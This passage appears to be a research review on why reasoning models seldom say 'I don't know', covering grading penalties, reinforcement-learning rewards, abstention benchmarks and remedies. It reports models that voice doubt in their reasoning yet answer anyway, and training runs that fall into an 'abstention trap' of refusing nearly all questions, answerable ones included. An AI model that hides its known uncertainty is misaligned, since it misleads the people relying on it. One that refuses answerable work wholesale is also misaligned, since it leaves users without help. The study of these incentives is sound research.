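Kalai and colleagues state that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. This applies to reasoning models as much as to any others. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

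They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

| Confidence in the rule | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
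|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. Without it, the same model should answer.

### When every training problem has an answer

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model directly, whereas a benchmark score affects a model only through what developers choose to build and release. Developers often train reasoning models on maths problems that all have a known answer, and reward only responses that match it, so "I don't know" is never rewarded.

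A common training method has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average for that problem. The table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the average under two reward schemes, for a group of eight attempts with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know".

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
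| Wrong answers score 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answers score −1 | +1.38 | −0.63 | +0.38 |

Under the simpler scheme, training discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as giving a wrong answer. The seven attempts also earn 0.29 on average, so the model learns to attempt an answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), the simpler scheme quickly reduced abstention to almost zero during training, while the scheme with a penalty kept it at a meaningful level.

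Likewise, a model trained only on sequences that follow a rule has never been rewarded for reporting that a sequence has no rule.

### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested four small models, two of them base models, before and after such training on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but that reply earned no reward on a solvable problem.

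After reinforcement learning, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. It was still allowed to abstain, so the change must come from the training. But it already answered most of these problems before training, so reinforcement learning made an existing weakness worse. Song and colleagues also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as a refusal, so they may have missed answers that pointed out the flaw in other words.

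Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from: a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. They also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a public version for each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

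When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer before answering, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained on unanswerable ones only as often as before, or less often. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

### Problems with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made maths problems unsolvable. Some were formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Others paired a story about cookies with a question about pencils, or left out a number needed for the solution. The table shows the share of these problems on which each model noticed the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

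| | Undefined variables | Mismatched question | Number missing, school maths | Premise missing, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44% | 98% | 44% | 15% |
| s1.1 (same model with reasoning training) | 18% | 57% | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 96% | 47% | 15% |
| o1 | 78% | 99% | 56% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 84% | 17% | 4% |

In the matched pair in the first two rows, reasoning training reduced abstention on three of the four sets. GPT-4o and o1 are not matched, but o1 abstained at least as often as every chat model in the table, so reasoning training doesn't always produce a model that answers everything.

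The models almost never abstained when the school maths problems were intact. Qwen abstained on about three of 582 problems and s1.1 on about one. These counts are too small to show whether s1.1 became worse at detecting gaps or only less likely to abstain when it detected them.

The chains of thought suggest that models report patterns largely because they do not readily abstain. On the school maths set, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its chains, on average at about the second step, but it abstained in only 17% of cases. "Perhaps", "maybe" and "might" were about four times as frequent per token when a number was missing, so the model did respond to the gap and was not just expressing doubt out of habit, as it might on solvable problems.

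Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning chains than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it is not. Similarly, o3 later rejected many rules it had proposed for the number series.

Fan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can spread the problem from one model to another, though they did not test a remedy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas, and it then wrote longer responses and abstained less on the school maths problems. R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so the smaller model was trained mostly on examples of answering unanswerable questions. The experiment does not establish that R1's responses to ordinary problems would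 have the same effect.

### Newer comparisons

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared chat and reasoning versions from six model families. They warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions still did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the chat versions did better at abstaining. All the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the 83 people in a small accompanying study.

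Part of this gap could arise because the reasoning models answer solvable questions better, which would widen it even if they abstained just as often. The statistical test compares the two gaps and doesn't separate these effects.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) gives the best test of reasoning during use, because it switched thinking on and off in 13 models. When the models received retrieved documents, thinking raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 percentage points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven.

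When models had no documents, thinking often replaced one kind of refusal with another. In 372 cases, it changed an abstention into a denial of the question's premise, and in 51 cases it did the reverse. If the premise is valid but no answer is available, the denial is a false claim, and the model should have admitted that it didn't know.

Effects are smaller in other fields. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen models abstained slightly less often on medical questions with thinking on. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings. Prompts to reason made the smallest models a little better at abstaining and those with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse. The later work confirms in more model families that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining, but the effect of switching thinking on depends on the model and the task.

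### What carries over to random data

A random series differs from an unanswerable question, such as a maths problem that lacks a number. The solver of that problem can say which number is missing, and more information would settle the answer. Nothing is missing from a series of five random numbers, so "there is no pattern" is a claim about the numbers. A model can support that claim only by testing candidate rules, because some rule always fits.

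The incentive to guess carries over to pattern-finding tasks, as long as training never included data without a pattern. The habit of stating doubts and then answering anyway probably carries over too, because it is rewarded in the same way when the task is to find a rule.

The measured loss of abstention is much less certain to carry over to number series. With either prompt, o3 and o4-mini called unrestricted random series random more often than the two chat models did. The reasoning and chat models are not matched pairs, so reasoning training might still have reduced the rate in o3 and o4-mini, but the number-series results give no evidence that it did.

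One possible reason is that calling a series random denies the premise of the question, which is different from admitting ignorance. The thinking models in *DeclineCraft* moved towards denial, which would be the right direction for a random series. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that o1 abstained better than GPT-4o on one of their sets of false-premise questions, although not in general. This evidence is suggestive at most, because neither comparison was designed to test this explanation.

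The right moment to stop differs as well. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their chain to identify missing information, so they trained four small models with a reward that penalises further reasoning after that point. This raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the chains by 44%. A number series has no such point, because the evidence against a pattern builds up only as candidate rules fail, and a model that stopped at its first doubt could miss one that the next test would have found.

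### Remedies and the patterns they can hide

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt that described situations in which a model should not answer. With this prompt, both chat and reasoning models abstained more often and refused few additional answerable questions, but the researchers doubt that it improves the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

Song and colleagues instead changed the training data, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward whenever the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right.

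| After training | Refused unanswerable word problems, standard → mixed | Solved school maths problems, standard → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% |

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. The three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

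Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions after the mixed training. Song and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. But their tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. Some of the training data also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because about 13% of the modified problems in a sample the researchers checked by hand were not valid unanswerable questions.

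Penalising wrong answers can train a model to stop answering altogether, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows with a small Qwen model on school maths. The model initially solved about 70% of the problems. With a penalty of about 3 points, answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that level within 40 training steps and kept answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty of about 9, the threshold was 90%. The model reached only 77% and 80% in two runs, and in both it stopped answering. It could have kept answering the easier problems, but training produced a general habit of refusing.

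*KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and shows that even a one-point penalty can cause it. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores above average. If this happens often enough early in training, the model learns to abstain before it learns to find the right answers, and once all its responses are the same, they provide no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also analyzes such collapses, as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a one-point penalty also fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence on every question, and proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining based on how often the model's attempts succeed.

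Another approach is to charge for misses as well. Suppose a right rule scores 1, a false pattern costs λ, "random" costs m if there was a pattern, and "random" otherwise scores 0. If the model's rule is either right or the series is random, stating the rule pays when

p > λ / (1 + λ + m).

With λ = 3, the threshold is 75% if there is no penalty for misses and 50% if the penalty is 2 points. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a reward of this type, which deducts a point for "I don't know" on a solvable problem. On an unsolvable one, it gives 0.3 points for abstaining and the full point only if the model also identifies what is missing.

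A difference series with one wrong term is a nearly ordered number series. In 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, for example, the gaps are 4, 3, 5 and 6 instead of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The gaps would differ even without the error, so a single error leaves few clues. But there are only 729 possible starting series, so specifying one takes 9.5 bits, and specifying the error takes at most 3.3 more. The pattern is real by the length test, so answering "random" is a miss.

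The next table shows the Ishikawa et al. study's judge verdicts on o3's and o4-mini's answers to the 100 series of this kind.

| | Acceptable rule | Rejected rule | "Random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, first prompt | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| o3, random-allowing prompt | 51 | 16 | 33 |
| o4-mini, first prompt | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| o4-mini, random-allowing prompt | 27 | 14 | 59 |

The prompt removed 20 bad rules and 13 good ones for o3, and 22 bad rules and 37 good ones for o4-mini. The good rules were lost on the pattern that was hardest to see. On the nearly geometric series, where the error stands out more, both models gave slightly more acceptable rules than before.

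Whether the random-allowing prompt is worth using depends on how often the data are random. Suppose o4-mini gets a mix of these series and unrestricted random ones, and every false pattern or failure to give an acceptable rule counts as one error. The prompt cut its false patterns on random series from 86% to 7%, so it reduces total errors if more than about 32% of the series are random. For o3, the break-even point is about 18%. Someone who expects mostly real but irregular patterns would do better with the original prompt, or with one that lets the model describe a rule and name the term that breaks it.
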